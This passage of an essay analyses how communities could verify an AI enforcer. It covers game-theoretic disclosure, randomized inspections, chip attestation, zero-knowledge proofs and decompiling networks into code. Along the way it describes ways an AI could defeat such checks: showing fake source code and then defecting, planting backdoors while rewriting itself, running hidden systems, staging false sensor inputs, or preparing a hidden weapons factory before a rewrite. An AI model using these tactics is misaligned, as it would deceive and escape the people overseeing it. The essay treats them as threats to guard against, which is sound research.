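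Secrecy can discourage useful activity. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams show that banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test when they can't see the regulator's model. Similarly, a community might give up vaccine research if it couldn't tell which laboratory work would bring a raid. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure can be best, for example when capital shortfalls are not very costly. This is weaker support for disclosure by an enforcer guarding against catastrophic weapons, because a single missed violation could be disastrous.

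### A secret that causes a war

Sometimes a player would gain by sharing a secret if it could control how others used it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), gives the formulas.

Suppose Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of a territory worth 1. If Country 2 refuses, they fight, the winner takes the whole territory, and each side loses 0.1 in the fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and Country 1 thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Country 2's army is strong.

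A strong Country 2 expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 could offer 0.6, which either would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2. It would then keep 0.8 if Country 2 is weak, and fight a war that leaves it with 0.2 on average if Country 2 is strong. The low offer is worth 0.65 on average, so Country 1 makes it. If Country 2 is strong, the two countries fight and waste 0.2 between them.

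A strong Country 2 could let Country 1 inspect its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. If Country 1 made a sneak attack on the right place, it would gain 0.1 and Country 2 would lose 0.2. Country 1 would lose more than 0.1 by attacking the wrong place, so it won't attack on a guess. After a full inspection, Country 1 would offer Country 2 0.6 and then attack, leaving it with 0.4. Country 2 does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

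The countries can avoid the war if Country 2 lets the inspectors in only after Country 1 commits to offering a strong opponent 0.7 and not exploiting the weak point.

| What a strong Country 2 does | Country 1's payoff | Country 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses nothing and fights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Discloses without conditions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Discloses only if Country 1 is bound | 0.3 | 0.7 |

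If Country 1 still offers a weak opponent 0.2, it expects 0.675 before learning which kind of opponent it faces, slightly more than the 0.65 it expected without disclosure.

If a coalition doubted an enforcer's strength, the enforcer would be in Country 2's position. It might have to prove it by showing its code or weights, which could also reveal how to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton point to this danger in neural networks without cleanly separated modules.

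The weak point also makes a refusal to disclose harder to interpret. If Country 2 had no weak point, it would open its bases whenever it was strong, so Country 1 would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Communities could draw the same conclusion about a secretive enforcer if it had nothing legitimate to hide. If Country 2 could show its army without showing its weak point, it wouldn't need to impose conditions. Developers could therefore avoid much of the problem by building an enforcer whose parts inspectors can examine separately.

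### Devices that disclose conditionally

In the general model, each player has private information, called its type. As in Kalai and colleagues' games, each player submits a commitment device that chooses its action, using a shared random signal if necessary. Here the device also decides, for each other player, whether to disclose its own player's type to them.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games, extending the one for players without secrets. The devices can sustain an outcome in equilibrium exactly when some joint policy could produce it and it gives every type of every player at least a minimum payoff. The minimum is what a player could expect, knowing only its own type, if the others pooled their information and punished it. The devices can therefore sustain any outcome that meets the minimum and is efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another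 doing worse.

The proof again relies on exact matching. If all the devices match the agreed ones, every player learns the others' types and acts as agreed. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and share their types only among themselves, because the deviator might use the information to soften the punishment.

Disclosure in this model is verifiable, so a player can stay silent but cannot lie. An earlier theorem by Forges has no verifiable disclosure, so it covers only bargains in which nobody gains by lying about their type. It does not cover the peace deal above, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong. The new theorem also assumes that devices can read each other and bind the players, that all players trust the random signal, and that they start with the same probabilities for each other's types. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present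 human institution or AI system has the transparency and powers of commitment the theorem requires.

Conditional disclosure is more likely to work when the enforcer has the secret, because the community then has to promise not to misuse what it learns, and a powerful enforcer can punish it for breaking that promise. If the community instead shows the enforcer its laboratories or defences, the enforcer has to make the promise, and the community again has to decide whether to trust it.

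### How programs carry out the conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt Oesterheld's simulating program to avoid the fragility of exact matching. Their version can return either an action or a decision about disclosure. It usually simulates the other programs to check whether they would disclose their types and play their parts, and if they would, it does the same. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking. The programs share the random numbers that trigger these exceptions, so their simulations of one another eventually stop.

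The exceptions leave a little room for cheating. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, a player that switches programs gains at most

*u*[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1],

which is about 2 per cent of *u* when ε is 0.01. But this limits only what the cheat can gain, and the victim may lose far more. At that setting, an enforcer would reveal its weak point to roughly one untrustworthy rival in a hundred.

Sharing source code creates another way for a secret to leak, because a rival might read it directly from the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for a player's strategy separate from the code for its private information. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what their devices agree to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside it. To use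 this method, a community would need an AI that could represent it and would have to trust whoever built the box.

### Publishing the odds of a search

An enforcer can also publish its policy in full and keep only its random choices secret. Suppose a community gains 2 by breaking a rule unseen and loses 8 if the enforcer catches it. If the enforcer checks with probability *p* and never misses a violation, the community's average gain from breaking the rule is

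2(1 − *p*) − 8*p* = 2 − 10*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 0.2 and negative when *p* is higher. The enforcer can publish the probability without helping rule-breakers, because they still don't know which days it will check. If it checked every fifth day on a published timetable, they could gain 2 on each of the other four days.

Publishing the probability may even help the enforcer, since a community that wrongly believed *p* was 0.1 would expect to gain from a violation. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who publicly commits to such probabilities does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both players choose at the same time. Without a commitment, an enforcer that expected everyone to comply would be tempted to save resources by not checking, and the communities would know this.

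A fixed quota of searches is easier to exploit. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) considers a rule-breaker who can count an inspector's past visits. With one visit in five days and the same gain and penalty, the paper's formula gives a 1/9 chance of a visit on the first day. If the inspector hasn't visited yet, the chance rises to 1/8, 1/7 and 1/6 on the next three days. A patient rule-breaker can wait until after the visit, then break the rule once, for an average gain of 8/9.

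If the enforcer instead makes a separate draw each day with *p* = 0.2, past visits don't help predict future ones, so there is no advantage in waiting. The enforcer still makes one visit every five days on average, but it needs spare capacity because about a quarter of five-day periods will require more than one visit.

The more a violation gains, the more often the enforcer has to search. If the gain were 72 instead of 2 and the penalty stayed at 8, the enforcer would have to search nine times in ten.

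However, committing to a policy is not always best. Leshem and Tabbach (2012) find in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* that when an authority can undo some of the harm and penalties are low enough, it does better by waiting to see how serious an offence is before deciding how hard to investigate. But they assume that an authority that commits must investigate every offence equally hard. An enforcer's program could commit it to investigating serious offences harder, which would avoid much of the disadvantage of committing.

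Police have used random policies designed for opponents who watch them. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, which has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007. ARMOR schedules more frequent visits to valuable targets and is designed on the assumption that attackers can learn the probabilities by observation. By January 2009, its checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, though that number doesn't show how many attacks they deterred. The US Coast Guard has a similar system, PROTECT (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012). Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reported that it was in use in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. These systems show that security forces can run random schedules for years, but not what would happen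 if they published the probabilities.

### Checking the draws afterwards

Secret draws give the enforcer a new way to cheat. It could announce the same odds for everyone, search a community it dislikes far more often, and attribute the difference to chance. Communities would eventually notice a large bias. If *p* were really 0.2, 35 searches in 100 days would happen by chance less than once in a thousand. But they couldn't tell whether the enforcer had deliberately skipped an ally on the one day that mattered.

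A commit-and-reveal scheme lets them check every draw. Before the month begins, the enforcer chooses a long random number, called a seed, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is easy to compute from the seed but practically impossible to reverse. Each day, the enforcer uses the seed, the date and each site's name to compute a number between 0 and 1 for that site, and it searches the site if the number is below 0.2. At the end of the month, it publishes the seed, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and recompute the draws.

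The enforcer could still try thousands of seeds in advance and pick one that spared its ally. To prevent this, the communities can add their own random numbers to the calculation after the enforcer has committed to its seed. They should commit to these numbers in advance too, because otherwise an ally who knew the seed could contribute last and choose the result.

Publishing a seed reveals every draw made with it, so the enforcer needs a new seed for each period. A verifiable random function lets it reveal one draw at a time. The enforcer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each date and site, the secret key produces exactly one valid number and a proof that anyone can check with the public key. The number looks random to everyone but the enforcer. If the calculation also includes a public random number that nobody knows until that morning, the enforcer can't warn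 its ally days ahead.

These methods show which sites the enforcer should have searched, but not whether it searched them properly. Communities might send witnesses to each other's searches. They would also have to treat a refusal to reveal a draw as cheating, and they would discover the cheating only after the day had passed.

### What an enforcer can safely publish

A piece of information is safe to publish if the enforcer's policy still works against someone who knows it.

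| Part of the procedure | When to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, penalties and limits on the enforcer's powers | In advance | People need to know them in order to comply or object |
| Probability of a search | In advance | It deters violations if it is high enough |
| Result of each random draw | After the search | Rule-breakers could use it beforehand |
| Method for picking out suspicious sites | Partly | Rule-breakers could avoid its triggers, but full secrecy discourages innocent activity |
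| Exploitable flaw in a detector | After repair | Rule-breakers could use it to escape every search |
| Weak points in the enforcer's defences | Only to parties bound not to attack them | Attackers could use them |

A detector's average error rate is much safer to publish than the flaw behind it. If a detector misses half of all violations, the enforcer can compensate by doubling the probability of a check from 0.2 to 0.4. But if rule-breakers know that wrapping a weapon in a certain material always hides it, even daily searches won't deter them. Keeping the flaw secret is only a temporary defence, since someone may discover it. The communities could appoint a few inspectors to examine such flaws in confidence and make sure the enforcer repairs them.

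Most of these secrets help the enforcer catch rule-breakers. Keeping its promise to leave rule-keepers alone requires much less secrecy, so it could publish the part of its program that limits what it may do to them. The secret part could still do harm, for example by reporting a false violation in a community whose mines the enforcer wanted. The published part should therefore control all punishment, and allow it only on evidence that the accused community can examine. This requires a clear boundary between the two parts. If a single trained network both detects violations and decides how to respond, its developers may be unable to publish how it decides without exposing how it detects violations.

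## Showing that the published program is the one in control

An AI can publish a trustworthy program and then act on a different one. Nisan Stiennon describes this trick in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about AI systems that verify each other's commitments. An AI writes DUPOC, presents it as its own source code and asks the other player to cooperate. The other player cooperates, and the AI defects.

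Stiennon concludes that cooperation also requires answering the identity question with a proof that the AI and the program it displays are the same. Stiennon thinks an AI could supply this proof by combining protected hardware, controlled start-up, audits of chip factories and compact proofs about chip designs. An older idea is to build a new machine while everyone watches.

### Building a machine under joint supervision

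In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Merging avoids some of this work, but the merged company has to keep its managers from pursuing their own interests. Two AIs could merge by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI once, while building it, which Dai considers much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running.

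Tim Freeman proposed a procedure for one AI, A, to convince another, B, that it runs a certain program. A and B together monitor the manufacture of a new machine and see that it runs the program. A then transfers all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. In 2009 Dai adapted the procedure for mergers and called it "secure joint construction". In this version B also transfers its resources and shuts down, leaving a single machine that runs a program both chose.

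Whoever hands over its resources first takes a risk, so Dai added a fallback rule. If only A hands over its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and the same applies to B. The machine carries out the joint plan only if both hand over their resources.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the machine would cooperate on behalf of both players if both had handed everything over, and defect on behalf of A if only A had. If B held back, it would get at most 1 instead of 3, and A would get at least 1, which A could have guaranteed itself without the machine. So neither AI loses by going first, provided the machine can tell whether the other has handed everything over. An AI that gave up most of its army and hid the rest could still cheat.

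### Merging and reading code lead to the same bargains

Dai conjectured that AIs can reach the same agreements by merging as by reading each other's code. Readers of the proposal tested this for two players, using a model of a merger in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback. If the plans match, the machine carries them out. If not, the players use their fallbacks. A player can deter the other from naming a different plan by choosing a fallback that holds the other to its security level. Tennenholtz's programs deter deviation in the same way.

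Players who swap programs can run a shared lottery, as the devices of Kalai and colleagues do. A merged machine can't do this if its plan only allows separate coin flips for each player. If the plan can include a shared lottery, both methods sustain every outcome that gives each player at least its security level on average.

A merged machine runs such lotteries more easily, because it can flip one coin for both players. Players who swap programs have to do so at the same moment or hide the random numbers they contribute.

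Dai wanted to do without courts and left the bargaining as a separate problem, so merging doesn't make the terms any fairer.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai responds to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai argues that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. Communities that divided enforcement among several AIs, hoping they would restrain each other, could lose this protection if the AIs merged.

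Dai also points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change how it works may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings a large advantage, the AIs that people can still correct would fall behind.

### When human communities do the building

Communities that have not yet built their enforcer are in a better position than AIs trying to verify each other, because they don't have to find out what an existing AI is running. They can send inspectors to the chip factory, the training run and the data centre, and each community can bring its own instruments.

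Where the system is built also matters. A commenter on *How could AIs see each other's source code?* argues that building something new on neutral ground is easier to trust than an audit at one party's site, where that party controls the surroundings and has reason to deceive the auditor. On neutral ground, neither side controls much or has many secrets to lose. Another commenter objects that this only moves the problem, because either side could secretly build a second agent that serves only that side.

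This objection is weaker for communities, which want an enforcer because they expect some of their neighbours to cheat. The enforcer could look for violations such as a hidden army, but a hidden back door in the enforcer itself would be much worse. In Freeman's procedure the old AI shuts down after the handover, but the communities and their engineers remain, and an engineer who knows of a flaw could exploit it years later.

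Dai's fallback rule is also harder to apply to people. A machine can't act exactly as a community would have acted unless someone has written down what that community wants. A simpler rule would be for each community to deliver its weapons to a guarded store, with the enforcer gaining control of them only if every community delivered by a deadline. Otherwise, the guards would return all the weapons. But a community would be vulnerable while its weapons were in the store, so it might prefer to deliver them in small instalments, as Schelling recommended.

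If the enforcer is a trained network, joint construction can at least establish where its weights came from. Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* explains that an auditor ordinarily cannot be sure that a set of weights resulted from given inputs, because repeating the training generally doesn't reproduce the weights. Inspectors who watched the original training would know which inputs produced the weights, but they still might not know how the network would behave.

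Not everyone can watch, either. A community that joins fifty years later has to rely on records kept by people who may have been its enemies.

### An arbitrator that checks promises

Communities that couldn't understand an enforcer might build another AI to judge it. Anni Leskelä considered a similar idea in 2020 for AI systems that can't read each other. Several systems of roughly equal ability would jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them had. The arbitrator would examine each system and report whether it intended to keep its commitments. Because the builders would watch each other, none could easily bias the arbitrator in secret. The arbitrator wouldn't need the power to punish, so systems that disagreed about laws might still accept it.

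Leskelä doubts that the arbitrator would be worth the resources it used. It would have to grow as the systems it judged grew, and the resources for this would come out of what they gained by trusting each other. Nobody knows how large its advantage over them would have to be. People have about 86 billion neurons, yet they still can't explain most of what a nematode worm does with 302. But the systems might need the arbitrator only until they had made their most valuable agreements.

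One reader questioned the comparison with the worm. Biologists know which of its neurons are connected but not how strongly, so they can't run a copy of its nervous system. An arbitrator with a network's weights could run the network as often as it liked, which should make its task easier than the biologists'.

The harder problem for the communities is that they would have to trust an arbitrator more capable than their enforcer. The arbitrator would be less dangerous if it controlled no weapons, but a false verdict could still put them under an enforcer that exploits them. So they would also need to know what program the arbitrator was running.

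### Reports signed by a chip

People who never saw the enforcer being built could use hardware attestation to check its software remotely. An attestation is a report of which software a machine is running, signed by a chip in that machine.

The process begins when the machine starts. A small program built into the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the next piece of software and records it before running that software. Each piece then does the same for the next, up to the enforcer's program and weights. The chip keeps the record in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. If *R* is the register's current value and *F* is the new fingerprint, the chip replaces *R* with

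H(*R*, *F*),

where H is the function that computes fingerprints.

The final value depends on every piece of software the machine loaded and the order in which it loaded them. A malicious program can't erase its own entry, because the software that launched it recorded its fingerprint first. It also can't add entries that bring the register back to the approved value, because finding them would mean reversing H, which is practically impossible.

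To request a report, the community sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs a message containing this number and the register's value, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. Because the number is new for each request, the enforcer can't reuse an old report from when it ran the approved program. The chip maker has signed a certificate for the matching public key, so the community can check that the report came from a genuine chip.

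A correct report shows what software the machine started with, but the register may not change if an intruder later takes control through a bug. Restarting the machine regularly would limit this danger by reloading the approved software. An enforcer that learns from experience poses a further problem, because its memories change every day and no fingerprint approved in advance can cover them. The communities could approve the fixed program and weights, but they would have to judge separately how new memories might change the enforcer's behaviour.

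Attestation can also help when both sides have secrets. Some processors provide an enclave, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner can't read. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), an enclave guarantees a customer that even an untrustworthy cloud provider can't read the customer's data in memory or run different code from what it promised.

A community may want to test an enforcer on scenarios that the enforcer mustn't see in advance, while the enforcer wants to keep its weights secret. Each needs protection from the other and from the machine's owner. MINT Research describes a solution based on the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree beforehand on open-source code for the enclave to run. In the enforcer's case, the code could take in the weights and the scenarios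 and release only the results. *Auditor in a box* describes the general aim as replacing a trusted third party with a trusted computer, for example when two countries want to verify the contents of a treaty.

All of this depends on the chip maker keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who obtained the key could certify a fake chip that reported whatever they liked. A powerful enforcer could bribe or threaten the maker to get the key. Researchers have also repeatedly published attacks that defeat the protections of widely used attestation hardware.

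The communities could reduce their dependence on one company by using chips from several rival makers and requiring all the reports to agree. They could also buy more chips than they need and dissect some at random. If 50 chips in a batch of 1,000 had a hidden alteration, dissecting 60 would find at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. But a single altered chip might be enough to let a different program take control, and the same inspection would find it only 6 per cent of the time.

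### Matching the fingerprint to the source code

A community also needs to know which fingerprint to expect. The machine runs a file that a compiler makes from the source code people read. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The community can then compile the published source for itself and compare fingerprints.

Trained networks don't fit this method well. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that open-source licences relied on a clear, reproducible relationship between source code and the finished program, and that large language models break this relationship. Reconstructing a model would require its training data, settings, software tools and hardware configuration as well as its code. A community can check that the enforcer has loaded a particular weights file, but it usually can't rebuild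 that file to confirm its origin.

Even for ordinary programs, the compiler may add behaviour that isn't in the source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Someone alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. They also make it insert both alterations whenever it compiles the compiler's own source code. They can then delete the alterations from the source. Anyone who reads the clean source and compiles it with the existing compiler will get another altered compiler.

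If two communities both used this compiler, their fingerprints would match, but both would be wrong. They could detect the problem with a second compiler written by someone else. They would use each compiler to build the suspect compiler from its clean source, then use the two results to compile that source again. If both compilers were free of tampering and the build was reproducible, the final files would be identical. A difference would be a reason to investigate. Chips are harder to check this way because individuals can't fabricate their own copies for comparison.

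### Proofs about a network's output

A zero-knowledge proof could show which network produced an output without relying on a chip maker's signature. By 2023 startups were promoting the idea for commercial AI. Fortune (2023) gave the example of OpenAI proving that its chatbot had written a poem without revealing the model's weights.

The enforcer would first publish a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint but also includes a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about the weights. Call the commitment *c*. When the network turns an input *x* into an output *y*, the enforcer proves this statement:

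there are weights *w* that match *c*, and the network with weights *w* turns *x* into *y*.

Anyone can check the proof, and it reveals nothing else about *w*.

Proof systems turn the network's calculation into a very large set of equations, then use random tests to check them together. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, makes up most of a network's work and shows why checking can be cheap. Suppose the enforcer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

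*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*.

This takes only three million multiplications. If *C* contains an error, the test will almost certainly detect it, as long as the numbers in *r* come from a large range and the enforcer couldn't predict them. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate tests that also keep the matrices secret.

Producing the proof takes much more computation than checking it. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported that zkGPT could prove a run of GPT-2, a far smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds.

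A modern graphics processor can run a 13-billion-weight model on a page or two of text in about a second, so proving the run could take several hundred times as long as the run itself. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger would need about a day for each proof on the same hardware. An enforcer could wait that long before fining a community, but not before stopping a missile. It could act first and supply the proof later, but a later proof would do little to help if the act was a seizure of power.

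The proof also does not show that the input was true. An enforcer could give the approved network a false report that a community was about to attack. The network might then order a raid, and the enforcer would have a valid proof that the approved network had given the order. To prevent this, the communities would need cameras and other sensors that sign their own data, and they would have to stop the enforcer from staging events in front of those sensors.

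### Whatever else the enforcer controls

Attestations and zero-knowledge proofs can show that the approved program ran, but not that no other program controls the weapons or the power supply. PaulK, a commenter on *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, says that detailed logs might convince an inspector that a certain program is running, but that proving nothing else is running requires knowing how much computing power the other party has.

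PaulK suggests that an inspector who did know this could use up the enforcer's spare capacity. Suppose the enforcer's computers can do 100 units of work a second and its approved program needs 70. The communities could make it use the other 30 on mathematical puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving nothing for secret plans. Another commenter replies that the enforcer might have a faster method than the inspectors expect, and so finish early. A fully occupied enforcer would also have no capacity to spare in an emergency. PaulK mainly imagines a lord imposing the puzzles on his vassals, whereas the communities would be asking an enforcer stronger than themselves to accept the puzzles.

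Monitoring whole data centres would give a broader view. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, proposes a system that fits existing hardware and discloses only information the parties agreed on in advance. Confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted. A commenter on the paper objects that the system applies only to computers enrolled in it. If monitoring made those computers slow and expensive, people would have a strong incentive to move serious work elsewhere. An enforcer that can build its own chips could also move its work to computers outside the system.

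A community could also repeat the enforcer's calculations on its own computer. *If you can't trust then verify* proposes a "Glass Perimeter" for data centres. A splitter on the incoming fibre-optic cable sends the same data to two parties, who process it on separate computers, and another splitter lets both see what leaves. The design is at an early stage but seems to need mostly existing technology. A community that had the enforcer's program and weights could use this setup to check that each output was the one the program and weights should have produced.

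This check avoids relying on chip makers' signing keys and the extra computation of zero-knowledge proofs, but it needs about as much computing power as the enforcer uses. A community without that much computing power could repeat a random sample of the calculations. If it repeated 1 per cent of them, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching an enforcer that forged 100 orders, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching one that forged a single order to seize the capital.

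The communities therefore need to check the most dangerous orders before anyone or anything carries them out. They could fit every major weapon with a lock that opens only for an order they have verified, and post their own guards at the locks. The same locks and guards could protect power stations and the factories that make the enforcer's spare parts. This would be practical while the communities still controlled these sites and could search for other such sites.

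The locks don't protect against a factory that the searchers miss. If a community thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the enforcer has a hidden system able to overpower the approved one, it can be at most 99 per cent sure that the published program is in control. That could be enough if the community would lose 20 from being exploited, but not if it would lose 1,000.

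## Rewriting an opaque AI, or putting a readable program in charge

Knowing which program controls an enforcer doesn't help a community that can't understand the program. If the program is a trained network, someone, perhaps the AI itself, could replace it with code that people can read. Alternatively, the communities could leave the network as it is and put a small, readable program between it and the weapons.

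### An AI that redesigns itself to be trusted

*Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (Leskelä, 2020) suggests that AI systems' ability to make believable promises might improve in a predictable way. Training could produce early systems as opaque as human brains, so others would struggle to believe their promises, however capable the systems were. But such systems might eventually understand intelligence better than human researchers do and rebuild themselves with a simpler design. They would have a reason to do so if being readable let them make deals that others would otherwise refuse.

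In *Proof of Collusion*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel similarly suggests that an agent whose code others can't read and trust may want to modify itself until they can. In the enforcer game, this would raise an honest enforcer's payoff from 1 to 3. But an enforcer that only appeared to have made itself readable could get 5, so a community can't treat willingness to be rewritten as a sign of honesty.

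Leskelä also writes mainly about AI systems that deal with each other, and warns that an elegant design is not necessarily understandable. A structure that is clear to a superhuman AI might still baffle the people who have to live under it.

Gietelink Oldenziel points out that an AI could plant a backdoor in its own code during the rewrite, and that finding it might take more computation than anyone has. He tentatively proposes "homomorphic retraining". Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In the proposal, a suspicious party would specify a general training procedure, and the AI would undergo it while keeping its design private. The training is meant to destroy any backdoor, but the essay doesn't explain why a general procedure would remove one that nobody can find.

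The danger is much smaller if the result is short enough to read in full, because then it matters little who wrote it. So a lot depends on how far anyone can reduce a trained network to short code.

### Turning trained networks into code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, made an early attempt with 62 simple tasks on lists of numbers. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory, and for each task they looked for the smallest network that got every test answer right. Their method, MIPS, simplified the network's weights, clustered its memory states, and searched for short formulas describing how the network moved between the clusters.

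In the network that added binary numbers, the memory states fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. MIPS turned the network into a few lines of Python that add column by column.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to infer the program from example inputs and outputs, solved 30 but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

| Kind of task | MIPS solved | MIPS failed |
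|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers digit by digit | Base 2 | Bases 3 to 7 |
| Adding up a list | Whole list so far, last 2 to last 7 numbers | None |
| Running total, keeping only the remainder | After division by 3 | After division by 4 to 8 |
| Simulating motion | Free movement, gravity, a spring | A magnetic field |
| Summarising a list | None | Largest, smallest or most frequent number so far |

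Some failures came from networks that stored information as continuous quantities instead of separate states. Others came from noise that put a few wrong entries into the tables MIPS used to work out its formulas.

Even a correct program can be hard to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplifying steps produced code full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. With those steps, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them.

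Later work has moved on to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, first translate a small transformer into an equivalent program, assuming that one of its components can be simplified without changing the output. The program can be very long, and ran to 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string. The researchers then delete every part that makes little difference to the answers, which in this case left three lines that count the characters and pick the most common one.

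Their method worked only on networks that had learned a general rule. The researchers trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 characters and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Networks for eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks still worked on the longer inputs, and all eight yielded short programs. In a second set of 17 tasks, which involved recognising patterns of symbols, 14 networks worked on the longer inputs and nine of those yielded programs. The method produced no programs for the six tasks, three in each set, whose networks failed on the longer inputs.

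This is a problem for a community, because the networks it would most like to read are those that rely on a patchwork of habits and might behave unpredictably in new situations. Huang and colleagues also doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a simple program, although parts of it might be.

They count a program as a success if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. That standard would be far too loose for explaining an enforcer, because the program could miss a rare input on which the enforcer betrays someone. But the communities could shut the network down and run the program instead. The mismatches would then make the enforcer less capable than the network was, though they would not hide anything it does from people who had read the program.

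In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried such replacements on attention heads, the components in real language models that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. They gave a language model examples of what each head attended to, and it wrote a Python program to reproduce the pattern. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

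The researchers then replaced a quarter of the heads in three of the models with programs. In the best case, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16 per cent. Scores on multiple-choice tests held up until programs had replaced 30 to 40 per cent of the heads. But the easiest heads to replace often contributed little. In GPT-2, deleting heads affected the test scores about as little as replacing them did, until roughly half had been deleted or replaced. The programs reproduced only which words each head drew information from. Trained weights still determined what information the head passed on, and the rest of the network stayed opaque.

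Developers could instead train a network to be readable from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers whose training forces most of their weights to zero. The parts responsible for a simple behaviour were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks that predicted text about as well. The researchers also trained a sparse network alongside an already trained ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. This might help people understand existing AIs. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the remaining weights could be understood individually, which was not true of ordinary networks. A community would still have to work out what all these weights do together.

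### What a readable version could still do

A readable enforcer might be too weak for the job. Leskelä notes that methods for making a model understandable generally restrict its design. Some researchers reply that many different models can usually perform the same task equally well, so at least one of them is probably simple. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence, especially when computing power is scarce and rivals are competing.

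Work on readable control programs gives the objection some support. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), a paper on programs that schedule jobs, acknowledges that larger programs can perform better but caps program depth at four levels because people struggle to understand large programs. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that if the best strategy needs something the method's small programming language lacks, such as a loop, the method may settle on a readable program that performs worse.

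Readable programs sometimes outperform trained networks, though. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues for having language models write an agent's strategy as code from the start, so that other agents can read it. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) tested programs written this way on 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot walk. The language model wrote a program, then revised it based on how it performed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best language model's programs averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for the best of the trained networks.

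The networks in that comparison were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the researchers trained each of them only once per task. Landing a simulated spacecraft is also very different from judging whether a laboratory is making a vaccine or a weapon. An enforcer would have to make that kind of judgement every day, and nobody knows how to write readable code for it.

An enforcer only has to be stronger than the rule-breakers, so a readable one that is weaker than an opaque AI might be enough if every community's own AI were weaker still. But it would be a poor choice if one community secretly had an unreadable AI that could defeat it.

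### What the AI did before the rewrite

Leskelä also objects that an AI may, before it rewrites itself, change something in the world that will later work in its favour. Inspecting the new code can't rule this out. Suppose the old AI builds an automated factory under a mountain and sets it to start making weapons in ten years. It then rewrites itself as an honest program with no record of the factory. The communities could read every line of that program and still be defeated by the old AI's plan. Leskelä adds that a more capable AI may know about possibilities that the inspectors haven't thought of.

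The best protection is to require the rewrite early, before the AI controls factories or can act without supervision. An AI that has only ever run on computers the communities monitor has had far less opportunity to prepare anything. If it had already run an economy for twenty years, a search for what it had prepared would have to cover everything it had touched.

### Trusting a successor

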